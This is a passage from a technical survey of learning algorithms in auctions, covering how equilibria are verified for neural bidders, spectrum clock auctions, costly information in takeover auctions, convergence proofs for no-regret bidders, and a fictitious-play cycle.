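As in the one-round grid check, sampling noise pushes the estimate up and the coarseness of the grid pushes it down. Pieroth and colleagues prove that, with enough simulations and a fine enough grid, the estimate is at least as large as the gain from any deviation whose bids vary smoothly with the bidder's information. The proof assumes continuous payoffs, but auctions violate this assumption because a tiny change in a bid can change the winner. For auctions they rely on a test in which the rivals play a known equilibrium and the true loss is zero. With many simulations and a fine grid, the estimate came close to zero.

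The table gives their results for sequential sales with one more bidder than items, after 10,000 training iterations, averaged over ten runs. The bidders shared one network.

| Payment rule | Rounds | Distance to equilibrium bids, REINFORCE | Distance, PPO | Verifier's loss, REINFORCE | Verifier's loss, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | 1 | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| First-price | 2 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.0013 | 0.0003 |
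| First-price | 4 | 0.011 | 0.006 | −0.0005 | −0.0016 |
| Second-price | 1 | 0.009 | 0.006 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| Second-price | 2 | 0.008 | 0.007 | 0.0033 | 0.0020 |
| Second-price | 4 | 0.014 | 0.007 | 0.0050 | 0.0039 |

Adding rounds barely affected PPO's accuracy. The learned bids lost at most 0.0003 in any row against rivals who play the equilibrium. Even the verifier's largest estimate, 0.0050, is about 1.5% of a bidder's equilibrium payoff.

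A true loss cannot be negative, so a negative entry means that the verifier's best strategy on the grid did worse than the learned one. The gap was large in a pricing game where one firm sees its competitor's price before setting its own, with estimates for the second firm as low as −0.086. The grid search therefore undervalued the best response by at least 0.086, and it could have missed a real gain of similar size.

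Contests gave similar results. In one, four contestants compete in pairs, everyone pays their bid, and the two winners meet in a final. Where a formula for the equilibrium is known, the learned strategies lost at most 0.0002. Without a formula, the verifier estimated losses of 0.003 to 0.008 for a contest between two weak and two strong players. The largest estimates, 0.033 with REINFORCE and 0.017 with PPO, came from a contest in which the players' information about a common prize was correlated.

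This approach is practical only for short games, because each extra round multiplies the number of games the verifier must simulate by the number of bids on the grid. Verifying a two-round game takes about two minutes on one graphics card, and a four-round game takes about five hours. *Algorithmic Predation* (2025), which applies the verifier to repeated price competition, reaches four rounds only with a 32-level grid.

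### Clock auctions for spectrum

Governments often sell radio spectrum by clock auction. In each round, the auctioneer announces a price for each type of license, and bidders state how many of each they want. The price rises for any type where demand exceeds supply, and the auction ends when there are no such types left. Because clock auctions can last a hundred rounds or more, *Understanding Iterative Combinatorial Auction Designs via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (d'Eon, Newman and Leyton-Brown, 2024) models a small part of one. Two bidders compete for one full license and four smaller licenses that each carry 60% of its bandwidth. Both have been bidding for three of the smaller licenses, which have become expensive, and each would like to switch to the full one.

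The rules do not let demand fall below supply, so the auctioneer cannot always accept both bidders' requests to drop licenses. In one design, it processes each bidder's whole request in turn, in random order. In the other, it processes individual licenses in random order, so each bidder may end up dropping only one. A bidder who drops only one smaller license has not freed enough bidding rights to take the full license, and it can lose a lot of value if the switch fails.

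d'Eon and colleagues trained bidders with PPO and with Monte Carlo counterfactual regret minimization (MCCFR). MCCFR keeps a table of every situation a bidder can face. For each action it records how much the bidder regrets not having taken it, and it plays actions in proportion to their regret. Outside two-player zero-sum games, theory guarantees only that this kind of method approaches a multi-round version of coarse correlated equilibrium.

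They ran each algorithm ten times on 50 games, which combined 25 sets of bidder values with the two designs. After training, they rounded each strategy to its most likely action in every situation. This let them compute an exact best response, so their losses are not lower bounds. Of the 1,000 runs, 904 ended in an exact equilibrium of the modeled game, and only 24 had a total loss above 0.1, the cutoff for discarding a run. In the largest of these games, bidding for whatever is most profitable at current prices had a total loss of 0.18 to 3.10. For MCCFR, they rounded the average strategy over training, so its successes don't show whether the last iterate converges.

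PPO succeeded partly because it was tuned. d'Eon and colleagues tried 60 random settings on six of their games, and many of them often led to very large losses. They kept the best one, which always came within 0.1 of equilibrium. They then moved to games with three bidders and up to 40,000 distinguishable situations without retuning. MCCFR still did well in the 46 of its 100 runs for which they could compute the loss within an hour. Of these, 36 reached exact equilibria, and none had a total loss above 0.03. They could check 37 of PPO's 50 runs, and almost all had a loss above 3, with most above 10. Other PPO settings might have worked, but an experimenter who could not measure the loss would not have known which to choose.

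Different runs on the same game often ended in different equilibria, and some equilibria appeared with only one of the two algorithms. With two bidders who each had at least three possible sets of values, processing licenses one at a time could lead to longer auctions and higher revenue, but with three bidders the effect reversed. d'Eon and colleagues write that they would have reached very different conclusions if they had looked at only one equilibrium per game.

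As in one-round auctions, learned strategies with a small utility loss can still have larger errors in situations that rarely arise. In *Reimbursement as a Revenue Instrument in Costly Clock Auctions* (2026), all 150 sets of learned strategies passed the test for a small utility loss, which allows 0.001 with two bidders. Only 141 also matched the strategies predicted by theory, and the largest differences could occur at histories the bidders seldom reached. Revenue still stayed within 0.0011 of the prediction in every run.

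### Takeover auctions and the cost of information

Before bidding for a company, a buyer can pay to investigate it. *How Much Due Diligence Before You Bid?* (Naboulsi, 2026) studies two bidders who compete in a first-price auction for a company worth the same to both. Each sees one or more noisy signals of that value and then bids. Every extra signal multiplies the number of situations a bidder must plan for, which makes these auctions large even though they have only one round.

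Naboulsi did not run all the algorithms on the same game:

| Version | What a bidder maximizes | Algorithms | How Naboulsi measured the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small auctions | Own profit minus the rival's | All nine in the next table | Exactly |
| Small auctions | Own profit | Fictitious play only | Exactly |
| Auction with eight signals per bidder | Own profit minus the rival's | PPO and its variant PPG | With a learned best response |

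Subtracting the rival's profit makes the game zero-sum, and it also changes the equilibrium. In the two-bidder auction with uniform values, a bidder who beats a marginal rival now gains v − α(v) and also deprives the rival of the same amount. The equilibrium condition becomes

$$-v + \frac{2\,(v-\alpha(v))}{\alpha'(v)} = 0,$$

which gives α(v) = 2v/3 instead of v/2. The distortion also affected Naboulsi's own results. When a bidder already owns 40% of the company, its average equilibrium bid rises from 2.03 to 2.27 in the zero-sum version but hardly changes when bidders maximize their own profit.

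The table below gives exploitability, the average of the two bidders' utility losses, in the zero-sum version. The common-value auction has five possible values and six possible bids. The neural methods trained for 150,000 auctions, and each of their results is an average over five runs.

| Method | How it works | Common value | Private values |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFR | Regret table over the whole game | 0.004 | 0.002 |
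| PSRO | Grows a pool of exact best responses | 0.005 | 0.007 |
| MMD | Regularized gradient steps on a table | 0.024 | 0.014 |
| REINFORCE | Policy gradient on a table | 0.076 | 0.060 |
| PPO | As above | 0.019 | 0.014 |
| PPG | PPO with separate phases for estimating payoffs | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Simple deep policy gradient | No limit on the size of updates | 0.235 | 0.091 |
| Deep CFR | CFR with networks instead of tables | 0.122 | 0.110 |
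| Neural fictitious self-play | Networks learn to respond to average past play | 0.508 | 0.283 |

PPO and PPG came far closer to equilibrium than the other neural methods. CFR and PSRO were even more accurate, and faster. In a longer run on the common-value auction, CFR took 69 seconds and PPO about 300. The comparison among neural methods somewhat favors PPO and PPG, because Naboulsi tuned the learning rate for the policy-gradient methods but used recommended settings for Deep CFR and neural fictitious self-play.

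These results add little to the puzzle about auctions. The game is zero-sum, so theory already gives a reason to expect average play to do well, as in matching pennies, which is why Naboulsi scored averages. In one test, PPO's averaged strategy had an exploitability of 0.021, compared with 0.052 for its current strategy. Naboulsi never ran PPO or any other neural method on the version economists would call the auction, where bidders maximize their own profit.

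For that version, fictitious play found strategies with a total loss of about 0.0001 in most cases. Naboulsi used them to calculate how many signals a bidder should buy. If the rival has one signal, a bidder's profit rises from 0.46 with one signal to 0.82 with five. The bidder should buy five signals when they cost almost nothing, but only one when each costs more than about 0.14. When both bidders choose, they buy less, because extra signals add less profit against a well-informed rival. At some prices each buys two signals, compared with three or four against a fixed rival. The exact number bought at each price depends on the bid grid. In one case a second signal appeared to lower a bidder's profit, but the effect disappeared when Naboulsi allowed more bid levels.

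Naboulsi solved the bidding game separately for each combination of signals and then compared the profits, so no algorithm learned how much to investigate. It is still unknown whether bidders who learn how much to investigate and how to bid at the same time would reach the same equilibrium.

### Checking with a learned best response

With eight signals per bidder, six possible values and six possible bids, Naboulsi's auction has about 6 × 10¹⁴ possible histories, too many for an exact check. So Naboulsi froze the trained strategies, trained a new PPO bidder against them, and measured how much it gained. The new bidder gained 0.999 against random bidding and 0.071 against a bidder who ignores the bad news implied by winning. It found no gain against the strategies that PPO and PPG had learned.

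This is good evidence that the strategies have no obvious weakness, but it does not show how close they are to equilibrium. Naboulsi tested the method on smaller auctions with known answers. With one signal, it estimated a true exploitability of 0.043 as 0.039. With three signals, it estimated a true 0.05 as only 0.028, and its estimates were reliable only above about 0.10. Its accuracy with eight signals is unknown. The test strategies were also mixtures of an equilibrium and random bidding, whose mistakes may be easier to exploit than those of a trained network.

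*A Dual-Positive Monotone Parameterization for Multi-Segment Bids and a Validity Assessment Framework* (2026) describes the same test for simulated electricity markets, where generators submit whole price schedules, and treats a sufficiently small gain as a sign of approximate equilibrium. A large gain proves that the strategies are not an equilibrium, but a small one may only mean that the retrained bidder learned badly.

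### Several equilibria

Unlike the one-round first-price auction with symmetric bidders, many of the auctions in this section have several equilibria, and the training setup can affect which one the bidders reach.

In the sequential second-price auction for two items, three bidders sharing a network learned the symmetric equilibrium, the only kind a shared network can represent. When Pieroth and colleagues gave each bidder its own network, both REINFORCE and PPO consistently led to a different outcome, in which two bidders bid more than half their value in the first round and the third bid less. The verifier estimated every bidder's loss at below 0.001, and all three earned about 0.247, almost the same as in the symmetric equilibrium. Pieroth and colleagues found no mention of such an equilibrium in the literature, and they have not proved that an exact one exists near these strategies. Under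 first-price rules, bidders with separate networks learned the symmetric equilibrium.

The random seed can also affect the outcome. In one version of their pricing game, where the firms' costs are related, the first firm's prices settled at different levels in different runs, typically between 2.2 and 3.7. The second firm always undercuts it slightly, so the first firm earns almost nothing at any of these prices and has little reason to prefer one over another.

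When an auction has several equilibria, "learners find the equilibrium" therefore combines two claims. The first is that training ends at some equilibrium, and a small utility loss is evidence for this. The second is that training ends at a particular equilibrium, and establishing this takes repeated runs with different algorithms and starting points. Even then, the result may not carry over to real bidders, who do not share networks or start from the same random weights.

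Pieroth and colleagues see learning as a way of selecting among equilibria, since it gives a definite answer when all runs agree. d'Eon and colleagues advise against treating the most frequent equilibrium as the most plausible, because the choice of algorithm affects which ones appear. They also steered their own bidders, by adding small rewards for simple bids and making opponents act at random 1% of the time during training. In an earlier attempt, they limited the auction's length, with a penalty for reaching the limit, and weak bidders learned to win licenses by threatening to bid until then. They recommend that an auctioneer comparing two sets of rules look at the whole range of equilibria found under each.

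## Repeated auctions between simple no-regret bidders

Proofs about learning bidders have come closest to the simulations in a setting much simpler than a clock auction. The same bidders compete for the same kind of item every round, and each usually has a fixed value for it, so a strategy is just a probability for each bid on a grid. The bidders use textbook learning rules instead of neural networks. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2023) argue in *Nash Convergence of Mean-Based Learning Algorithms in First Price Auctions* that some real auctions look like this, for example when a few large travel websites compete repeatedly for the ad slot next to hotel searches. They also cite evidence that advertisers' behavior on Bing was consistent with no-regret learning.

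When values are fixed, economic theory predicts that a first-price auction raises almost the same revenue as a second-price auction with truthful bids. Suppose values and bids are whole numbers of cents, ties are broken at random, and everyone bids less than their own value, or zero if their value is zero. Then in every equilibrium of the first-price auction where bidders don't randomize, the price is within two cents of the second-highest value.

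### Multiplicative weights and the mean-based property

A bidder using multiplicative weights keeps a running total S(b) for every possible bid b. The total is what b would have earned so far against the bids that the rivals actually made. After t rounds, the bidder chooses each bid with probability proportional to

$$e^{\varepsilon_t S(b)},$$

where the learning rate ε_t shrinks over time, for instance as 1/√t.

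Suppose a bidder has value 4 and a single rival, who has bid 1 in half of the rounds and 2 in the other half. A bid of 2 would have earned 2 × (½ + ¼) = 1.5 per round on average, and a bid of 3 would have earned 1. After t rounds the totals differ by 0.5t, so the bidder is e^(−0.5√t) times as likely to bid 3 as to bid 2. That ratio is 0.14 after 16 rounds, 0.007 after 100 and 0.00005 after 400. It shrinks toward zero in the same way for any bid whose average payoff stays below the best bid's by a fixed amount.

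An algorithm is mean-based if there is a sequence γ_t, shrinking to zero, such that whenever one bid's past average payoff is behind another's by more than γ_t times the largest possible value, the algorithm chooses the bid with the lower average with probability at most γ_t. Two other mean-based rules appear in the experiments below. Follow the Leader always picks the bid with the best past average, and ε-greedy does the same except that it bids at random in a small and shrinking share of rounds. Follow the Leader can have large regret, so being mean-based does not guarantee low regret. Deng and colleagues point out that multiplicative weights is no longer mean-based if it multiplies each round's payoff by that round's own, shrinking learning rate, because early rounds then count more than late ones.

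The mean-based property already excludes the copied-bid outcome, in which two bidders with value 1 both bid zero in 37% of rounds. Always bidding zero would earn only 0.18 per round, because it wins half of the ties, while always bidding slightly above zero would earn 0.37. A mean-based bidder would therefore soon stop bidding zero.

### Random values after a phase of random bids

Feng, Guruganesh and colleagues (2020), in *Convergence Analysis of No-Regret Bidding Algorithms in Repeated Auctions*, proved convergence for bidders who each draw a new value in every round from H evenly spaced levels and learn separately what to bid at each level. All bidders start with a long exploration phase, bidding at random whatever their value, and then switch to a mean-based algorithm.

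In a second-price auction with any number of bidders, everyone bids truthfully in each round after exploration with probability close to one. During exploration, each bidder faces random rival bids, so every untruthful bid sometimes earns less than a truthful one, and truthful bidding builds up a lead. Later rounds cannot reduce this lead, because truthful bidding is never worse than another bid. Once the rivals are truthful, their random values keep their bids varied, so the lead keeps growing. The guarantee requires a lot of exploration. For two bidders and ten equally likely values, the formula gives about 7.7 million random rounds to bring the probability of one source of failure below 1%.

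The theorem for first-price auctions covers only two bidders with uniform values. With high probability, each bids half its value after exploration, rounded up to the next allowed bid. The proof is harder because the best bid depends on how the rival bids, so the lead that bidding half the value gains during exploration can shrink later.

Here, each bidder learns the equilibrium bid during the exploration phase, before anyone has responded to anyone else. Against a rival who bids uniformly at random, a bid b wins with probability b and earns b(v − b) on average, which is largest at the equilibrium bid, v/2. With another prior, bidders would learn the wrong bid. If a value below x has probability x², for example, the two-bidder equilibrium bid is 2v/3, but v/2 still earns the most during random exploration. The theorem shows that mean-based bidders stay at the equilibrium once they have found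 it, but not that they would reach it from elsewhere.

Feng and colleagues ran experiments with ε-greedy bidders who had ten value levels and cut their share of random bids from 100% to 5% over five million rounds. The bidders reached the equilibrium in both auction formats, and so did three bidders in a first-price auction. For 100 levels, the researchers trained two neural networks by deep Q-learning, which estimates how much each bid will earn, and these also ended up close to equilibrium after 400,000 steps. The proofs do not cover these runs, because for ten levels the first-price theorem requires the share of random bids to fall below 0.025%.

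### How many bidders share the highest value

*Auctions Between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies two mean-based bidders with fixed values in a first-price auction. If the bidders' play converges, it converges to a coarse correlated equilibrium in which the bidder with the higher value bids close to the lower value. Deng and colleagues note that this result does not establish when play converges. They find that the answer depends on how many bidders share the highest value, and their result does not require an exploration phase.

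Their proof removes bids from the bottom up. Suppose two bidders each value the item at 4 and can bid 0, 1, 2 or 3. The table gives a bidder's average payoff from each bid, depending on what the rival has done so far.

| Rival's past bids | Bid 0 | Bid 1 | Bid 2 | Bid 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 and 3 equally often | 0.50 | 1.13 | 1.25 | 0.88 |
| 1, 2 and 3 equally often | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
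| 2 and 3 equally often | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Always 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A bid of 1 does better than a bid of 0 if the rival ever bids 0 or 1, so both bidders stop bidding 0. Once neither bids 0, a bid of 1 does worse than a bid of 2, so they stop bidding 1 too. A mean-based algorithm still makes bad bids occasionally, and most of the proof shows that these rare bids cannot reverse the process.

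When three or more bidders share the highest value, they eventually stop making any bid except one below that value. If three bidders have value 4 and two of them bid 2, the third earns 2/3 by also bidding 2 and 1 by bidding 3. Deng and colleagues prove that, for every mean-based algorithm, the top bidders' strategies converge to this bid with probability one, which is last-iterate convergence.

When exactly two bidders share the highest value, the process stops one step earlier. If both bid 2, neither gains by moving to 3, as the last row of the table shows, and if both bid 3, neither gains by moving down. Both outcomes are equilibria unless a third bidder's value is only one below theirs. Deng and colleagues prove that the two bidders play one of these equilibria in a share of rounds that tends to 100%. This is stronger than the usual time-average convergence, but the strategies may still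 fail to settle. For two bidders with value 3, Deng and colleagues construct a mean-based algorithm that can bid 1 in almost every round and yet bid 2 with probability 1 in infinitely many rounds.

The equilibrium the bidders reach depends on the algorithm. In 1,000 runs with two bidders of value 4, ε-greedy ended at bids of 2 in 868 runs and at bids of 3 in 132. Multiplicative weights ended at 3 every time. The payoffs may explain the difference. A bid of 2 has a higher average payoff than a bid of 3 only if the rival has bid 0 or 1 more than half as often as it has bid 3. The random bids of ε-greedy are 0 or 1 twice as often as they are 3, which favors 2. When 2 and 3 have similar averages, multiplicative weights mixes them and almost never bids lower, which favors 3.

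When only one bidder has the highest value, convergence can fail. Deng and colleagues give an example with values 10, 7 and 7, in which all three bidders use Follow the Leader. The first always bids 7. The other two lose whatever they bid, so all their bids have the same average payoff, and the tie-breaking rule can make them repeat the bids (6, 1), (1, 6) and (1, 1) forever. In every third round, the first bidder could have won with a bid of 2. It still bids 7 because that bid has the best past average, 3 per round, compared with 2.67 for a bid of 2 or 6. One third of the rounds are therefore not in equilibrium. However, the highest-value bidder wins every round at a price of 7, as it would in equilibrium.

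Similar behavior appeared in simulations of 20,000 rounds with two bidders whose values were 8 and 6. Under ε-greedy, the first bidder switched between bidding 5 and 6, and the second between 3 and 5. When the first bids 6, the second can win only against the first's occasional random bids, and 3 is its best bid against those. The first then drops to 5, the second rises to 5 to share the wins, and the first returns to 6. Under multiplicative weights, the first bidder appeared to settle at 6, while the second kept changing its bids with little effect on its payoff.

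These theorems describe what happens after infinitely many rounds, and the proof for three bidders allows convergence to take an enormous number of rounds. Each time the proof removes another bid, its time horizon grows by a factor of at least 8NV, where N is the number of bidders and V is the largest possible value. For three bidders with value 10, the final horizon is more than 10¹⁶ times as long as the first stage. The simulated bidders converged far sooner, and Deng and colleagues leave the true speed of convergence as an open question.

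### Gradient ascent has a shorter memory

Online gradient ascent is the projected gradient rule that Bichler and colleagues ran on their grids, here with one value per bidder. A bid's probability cannot fall below zero, so once it reaches zero the algorithm keeps no record of how far behind the bid was.

For example, suppose a learner has three actions, and for 10,000 rounds the payoffs are 0.1 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. The learner ends up always playing B. Then the payoffs change to 1 for A, 0 for B and 0.9 for C. With a step size of 0.01, gradient ascent stops playing B after 158 more rounds, although B's average payoff so far is still 0.98 and A's is only 0.11. A mean-based algorithm would still be playing B almost all the time.

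After those 158 rounds, the learner plays A with probability 0.58 and C with probability 0.42, even though C's payoff was 0.1 lower than A's in every round. Both probabilities started again from zero and grew because A and C did much better than B. The learner would eventually drop C if the payoffs stayed the same. But if play keeps cycling, C can return in each cycle, so gradient ascent can keep playing strictly dominated actions. Under multiplicative weights with a constant learning rate, the probability of C relative to A would shrink in every round.

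The proof by Deng and colleagues therefore does not carry over to gradient ascent. Researchers still have a practical reason to study gradient ascent, because a seller who knows that a buyer uses a mean-based algorithm can exploit the algorithm, and nobody has found a similar way to exploit gradient ascent. In 2025, Ahunbay and Bichler proved that gradient ascent converges when at least three bidders share the highest value, but the cases with one or two such bidders remained open.

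### The 2026 theorem on gradient ascent

Ahunbay and colleagues solved it in June 2026 for the price and the winner. Values are whole numbers v₁ ≥ v₂ ≥ … and everyone bids below their own value. The two bidders with the highest values use gradient ascent with suitably shrinking steps, and the others may do anything. In the long run,

- the winner's value is at least v₁ − 2 on average, and
- the seller's revenue is at least v₂ − 2 on average.

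If v₁ exceeds v₂ by at least two, the share of rounds in which the first bidder bids exactly v₂ tends to 100%, so it wins at a price of v₂. The theorem does not cover the losers' bids, which kept changing and caused the failures in the case with a single top bidder. It therefore guarantees the winner and the price in the long run, but not that every bidder's strategy converges.

The proof needs a quantity that rises as the bidders learn, and several natural candidates fail. One is the average second-highest bid, which competition might be expected to push up. Suppose the values are 5 and 3, the first bidder bids 0 to 4 with probabilities 0.5, 0.1, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.15, and the second bids 0 to 2 with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. After one gradient step of size 0.01, the average second-highest bid falls from 0.1400 to 0.1393. Another candidate is the two bidders' combined utility loss, which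 would have to fall, but at another pair of strategies it rises after a step from 0.75 to 0.756.

Ahunbay and colleagues instead build a separate function h of the strategies for each bid, or small group of bids, they want to remove. A gradient step changes h by roughly the step size times a rate that depends on the current strategies. Since h is bounded above, its average rate over many rounds cannot stay above zero. If the rate is always at least the probability of a certain bid, the average probability of that bid must go to zero. The argument also requires that the slope of h never points towards negative probabilities, so that forcing the probabilities back into the valid range can only make h rise faster.

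The last stage of the proof for values 5 and 3 is small enough to calculate. Suppose the first bidder has only the bids 2 and 3 left, and bids 2 with probability p. Let the second bidder choose between 1 and 2, and bid 2 with probability q. The first bidder earns 2 from a bid of 3 and 3(1 − q/2) from a bid of 2. The second earns p/2 from a bid of 2 and nothing from a bid of 1. With very small steps, p therefore changes at rate (1 − 1.5q)/2 and q at rate p/4. Take

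$$h = -2p^2 - 6(1-q)^2.$$

The rate of change of h is −4p · (1 − 1.5q)/2 + 12(1 − q) · p/4, which simplifies to p because the terms with q cancel. Since h starts no lower than −8 and can never exceed 0, the first bidder cannot keep bidding 2. The table shows how both bidders behave with a step size of 0.4.

| Round | p (first bidder bids 2) | q (second bidder bids 2) | h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −4.34 |
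| 3 | 0.87 | 0.39 | −3.75 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.67 | −2.64 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.97 | −1.64 |
| 12 | 0.61 | 1.00 | −0.75 |
| 15 | 0.31 | 1.00 | −0.20 |
| 19 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The first bidder initially moves away from its equilibrium bid of 3, because the second bidder rarely bids 2 and a low bid usually wins. These low bids give the second bidder a reason to compete, which then drives the first bidder back up to 3. Throughout, h rises, while p and the distance to equilibrium both rise and fall.

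In the full auction, the proof removes the first bidder's bid of 0, then 1 and 4 together, and finally 2. The function for each stage assumes that the earlier bids are gone, so Ahunbay and colleagues add the functions with much larger weights on the earlier ones. These weights offset any errors that remaining low bids cause in the later stages.

Eliminating the lowest bids required a new kind of function. Earlier work used quadratic functions, which compare a low bid with an even mixture of the higher ones. If two bidders with value 5 both bid 0, each earns 2.5. Spreading one's bids evenly over 1, 2, 3 and 4 also earns (4 + 3 + 2 + 1)/4 = 2.5, so the quadratic function does not rise. With three bidders tied at 0, each earns only 1.67 and the even mixture is better, which is why the earlier proof needed three bidders with the highest value. The new functions are cubic and shift the mixture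 slightly towards the lowest of the remaining bids. In the example, this puts more weight on a bid of 1, which earns 4, so the mixture earns more than 2.5.

Adding the functions gives constants that grow exponentially with v₂, so the theorem provides no useful estimate of how many rounds real bidders would need. Ahunbay and colleagues suspect that better weights in the sum could fix this for auctions. They also leave open whether similar results hold for multiplicative weights and for bidders with random values, the setting of most of the neural and grid experiments.

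### Bidders with no swap regret

A stronger learning rule, one that minimizes swap regret, gives a faster guarantee. Swap regret extends internal regret by letting a bidder replace several bids at once instead of just one, as in "bid 4 whenever I bid 2, and 5 whenever I bid 3". If every bidder's average swap regret goes to zero, average play approaches the set of correlated equilibria, which in first-price auctions all have prices close to v₂.

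Ipsen and Skoulakis (2026), in *Revenue Guarantees of No-Swap-Regret Dynamics in First Price Auctions*, calculated how quickly the revenue gets there. Bids range from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/k. If no bidder can gain more than ε on average by any replacement rule, revenue is at least

$$v_2 - \frac{3}{k} - \Theta(\varepsilon k^2),$$

where the last term is at most a constant times εk². Extending older proofs to approximate equilibria gave an error that grew faster than any power of k. With the best standard algorithm, the new bound means that revenue comes within about three grid steps plus ε of v₂ after a number of rounds proportional to k⁵/ε². For ten grid steps and ε = 0.1 that is ten million, before constants.

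Their proof adds up what the two highest-value bidders would gain by moving from their current bids to each higher bid, up to two steps below v₂. Suppose both have value 1, k is 10, and both bid 0.3, so that each earns 0.35. Moving to 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8 would change a bidder's payoff by 0.25, 0.15, 0.05, −0.05 or −0.15, which adds up to 0.25. The price plus the gains of both bidders is then 0.3 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.8. Ipsen and Skoulakis prove that, whatever everyone bids, this total is at least v₂ − 3/k. Low swap regret limits the average gain from replacing any one bid with another to ε, and there are at most about k² such replacements, so the average price must be at least about v₂ − 3/k − k²ε.

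The number of rounds is now polynomial, unlike in the gradient ascent theorem, and the revenue guarantee is about as strong, within three grid steps of v₂ instead of two. But bidders have to run a more complicated algorithm. The standard no-swap-regret algorithm, by Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour, keeps a separate ordinary learner for each possible bid, to find what the bidder should have played instead of that bid. With eleven bids there are eleven learners, each with its own probabilities over bids. In every round, the bidder has to solve a system of equations to find probabilities that stay the same when it draws a bid from them and then redraws from that bid's learner. Newer algorithms avoid this step but average their learning over several time scales. Gradient ascent needs only one set of probabilities and a simple correction.

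Ipsen and Skoulakis ran the Blum–Mansour algorithm with three bidders on a grid of ten steps. The highest value was 1, the lowest was 0, and the middle one, v₂, varied between them. In every case, average revenue rose above v₂ − 0.1 much sooner than their bound guarantees. Grids of 30 and 50 steps led to higher revenue but took longer. They also set each bidder's value to 0 or 1 with equal probability, a case their theorem does not cover. With two to five bidders, revenue approached the average second-highest value, which is 0.25 for two bidders and 0.81 for five. With two bidders, a bidder with value 1 has to randomize in equilibrium, bidding below x with probability 1/(1 − x) − 1 for x up to one half. Averaged over all rounds, the learners' bids closely followed this distribution.

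## A small auction in which fictitious play cycles

When values can only be 0 or 1, as in the last experiment by Ipsen and Skoulakis, a bidder with value 1 has to randomize in equilibrium. Heymann found in September 2026 that in a small auction of this kind, fictitious play moves away from the equilibrium and cycles around it forever.

In fictitious play, each bidder best-responds to the frequencies of its rival's past bids, so after 1,000 rounds one new bid changes those frequencies by only about a thousandth.

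### The auction and its equilibrium

Each of two bidders has value 1 with probability 1/3 and value 0 otherwise. They may bid 0, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, and each wins half the time if they tie. A bidder with value 0 bids 0, since winning with a higher bid would lose money. A bidder with value 1 always does better by bidding 0.1, which earns at least 0.6, than by bidding 0, which earns at most 0.5.

In the only symmetric equilibrium, a bidder with value 1 bids 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 with probabilities 4/13, 3/13 and 6/13. To check this, count the rival's bids over both of its possible values. It bids 0 with probability 26/39, 0.1 with probability 4/39, 0.2 with probability 3/39 and 0.3 with probability 6/39. A bid beats all lower bids and half of the equal ones, so the three bids earn

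$$0.9\cdot\frac{26+2}{39},\qquad 0.8\cdot\frac{26+4+1.5}{39},\qquad 0.7\cdot\frac{26+4+3+3}{39}.$$

All three equal 42/65, about 0.646, so the bidder has no reason to prefer one to another.

### Once round the cycle

The table shows what a bidder with value 1 earns if its rival makes the same bid whenever the rival's value is 1.

| Rival's bid when its value is 1 | Payoff of 0.1 | Payoff of 0.2 | Payoff of 0.3 |
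|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.750 | 0.800 | 0.700 |
| 0.2 | 0.600 | 0.667 | 0.700 |
| 0.3 | 0.600 | 0.533 | 0.583 |

The best reply to a bid of 0.1 is 0.2, to 0.2 is 0.3, and to 0.3 is 0.1, so the best replies form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors.

Heymann studies a continuous-time version in which both bidders share the same record, as in symmetric self-play. Suppose that 0.2 has just overtaken 0.1 as the best reply, and 0.3 trails both by s/60. (Multiplying payoff differences by 60 turns them into whole numbers in the table.) Both bidders now bid 0.2 whenever their value is 1. As they do so, the old record keeps a shrinking weight w in the frequencies, and the new bids of 0.2 get the weight 1 − w. Payoff differences are weighted averages in the same way. Against the old record 0.2 led 0.3 by s, and against constant bids of 0.2 it trails by 2, so 0.3 catches up when

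$$ws - 2(1-w)=0, \qquad\text{or}\qquad w=\frac{2}{s+2}.$$

Meanwhile 0.1, which started level with 0.2, has fallen behind by r = 4(1 − w) = 4s/(s + 2). The bidders switch to 0.3. By the same calculation, they stay there until 0.1 catches up, when 0.2 trails by q = 3r/(r + 1). Then they bid 0.1 until 0.2 catches up, when 0.3 trails by 3q/(q + 3). Substituting each formula into the next gives the gap after one full round of the cycle:

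$$P(s)=\frac{12s}{9s+2}.$$

At the equilibrium all three bids earn the same, so s = 0. Near it, P(s) is about 6s, so each turn multiplies a small gap by about six. This factor follows from the table. While both bid 0.2, the bid of 0.1 falls behind twice as fast as 0.3 catches up. While both bid 0.3, the bid of 0.2 falls behind three times as fast as 0.1 catches up. During the run at 0.1 the two speeds are equal, so the factor for a full turn is 2 × 3 × 1 = 6.

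The gap stops growing when 9s + 2 = 12, or s = 10/9. The slope of P there is 1/6, so a small deviation from this cycle shrinks to about a sixth of its size with each turn. From s = 0.01, successive turns give 0.057, 0.27, 0.74, 1.02 and 1.10. From s = 2, they give 1.2, 1.125 and 1.113. Fictitious play therefore approaches the same cycle from inside and outside. The next table follows one turn of the cycle, starting at round 1,000.

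| Round | Bid since the previous row | Share of 0.1 so far | Share of 0.2 | Share of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | | 44% | 11% | 44% |
| 1,556 | 0.2 | 29% | 43% | 29% |
| 3,778 | 0.3 | 12% | 18% | 71% |
| 6,000 | 0.1 | 44% | 11% | 44% |
| Equilibrium | | 31% | 23% | 46% |

The next turn lasts until round 36,000. Since every turn is six times as long as the one before, the averages never settle either.

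If both bidders with value 1 randomized according to the recorded frequencies, each could gain only 0.8% to 1.2% of its payoff by switching to its best response. Many of the neural-network runs ended with losses of that size. A bidder loses more against its rival's actual bids. While both bid 0.1, for example, a bid of 0.2 would earn 0.80 instead of 0.75, but they stay at 0.1 because the record still contains so many bids of 0.3 that 0.1 earns more against it.

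### A tie that pays nobody

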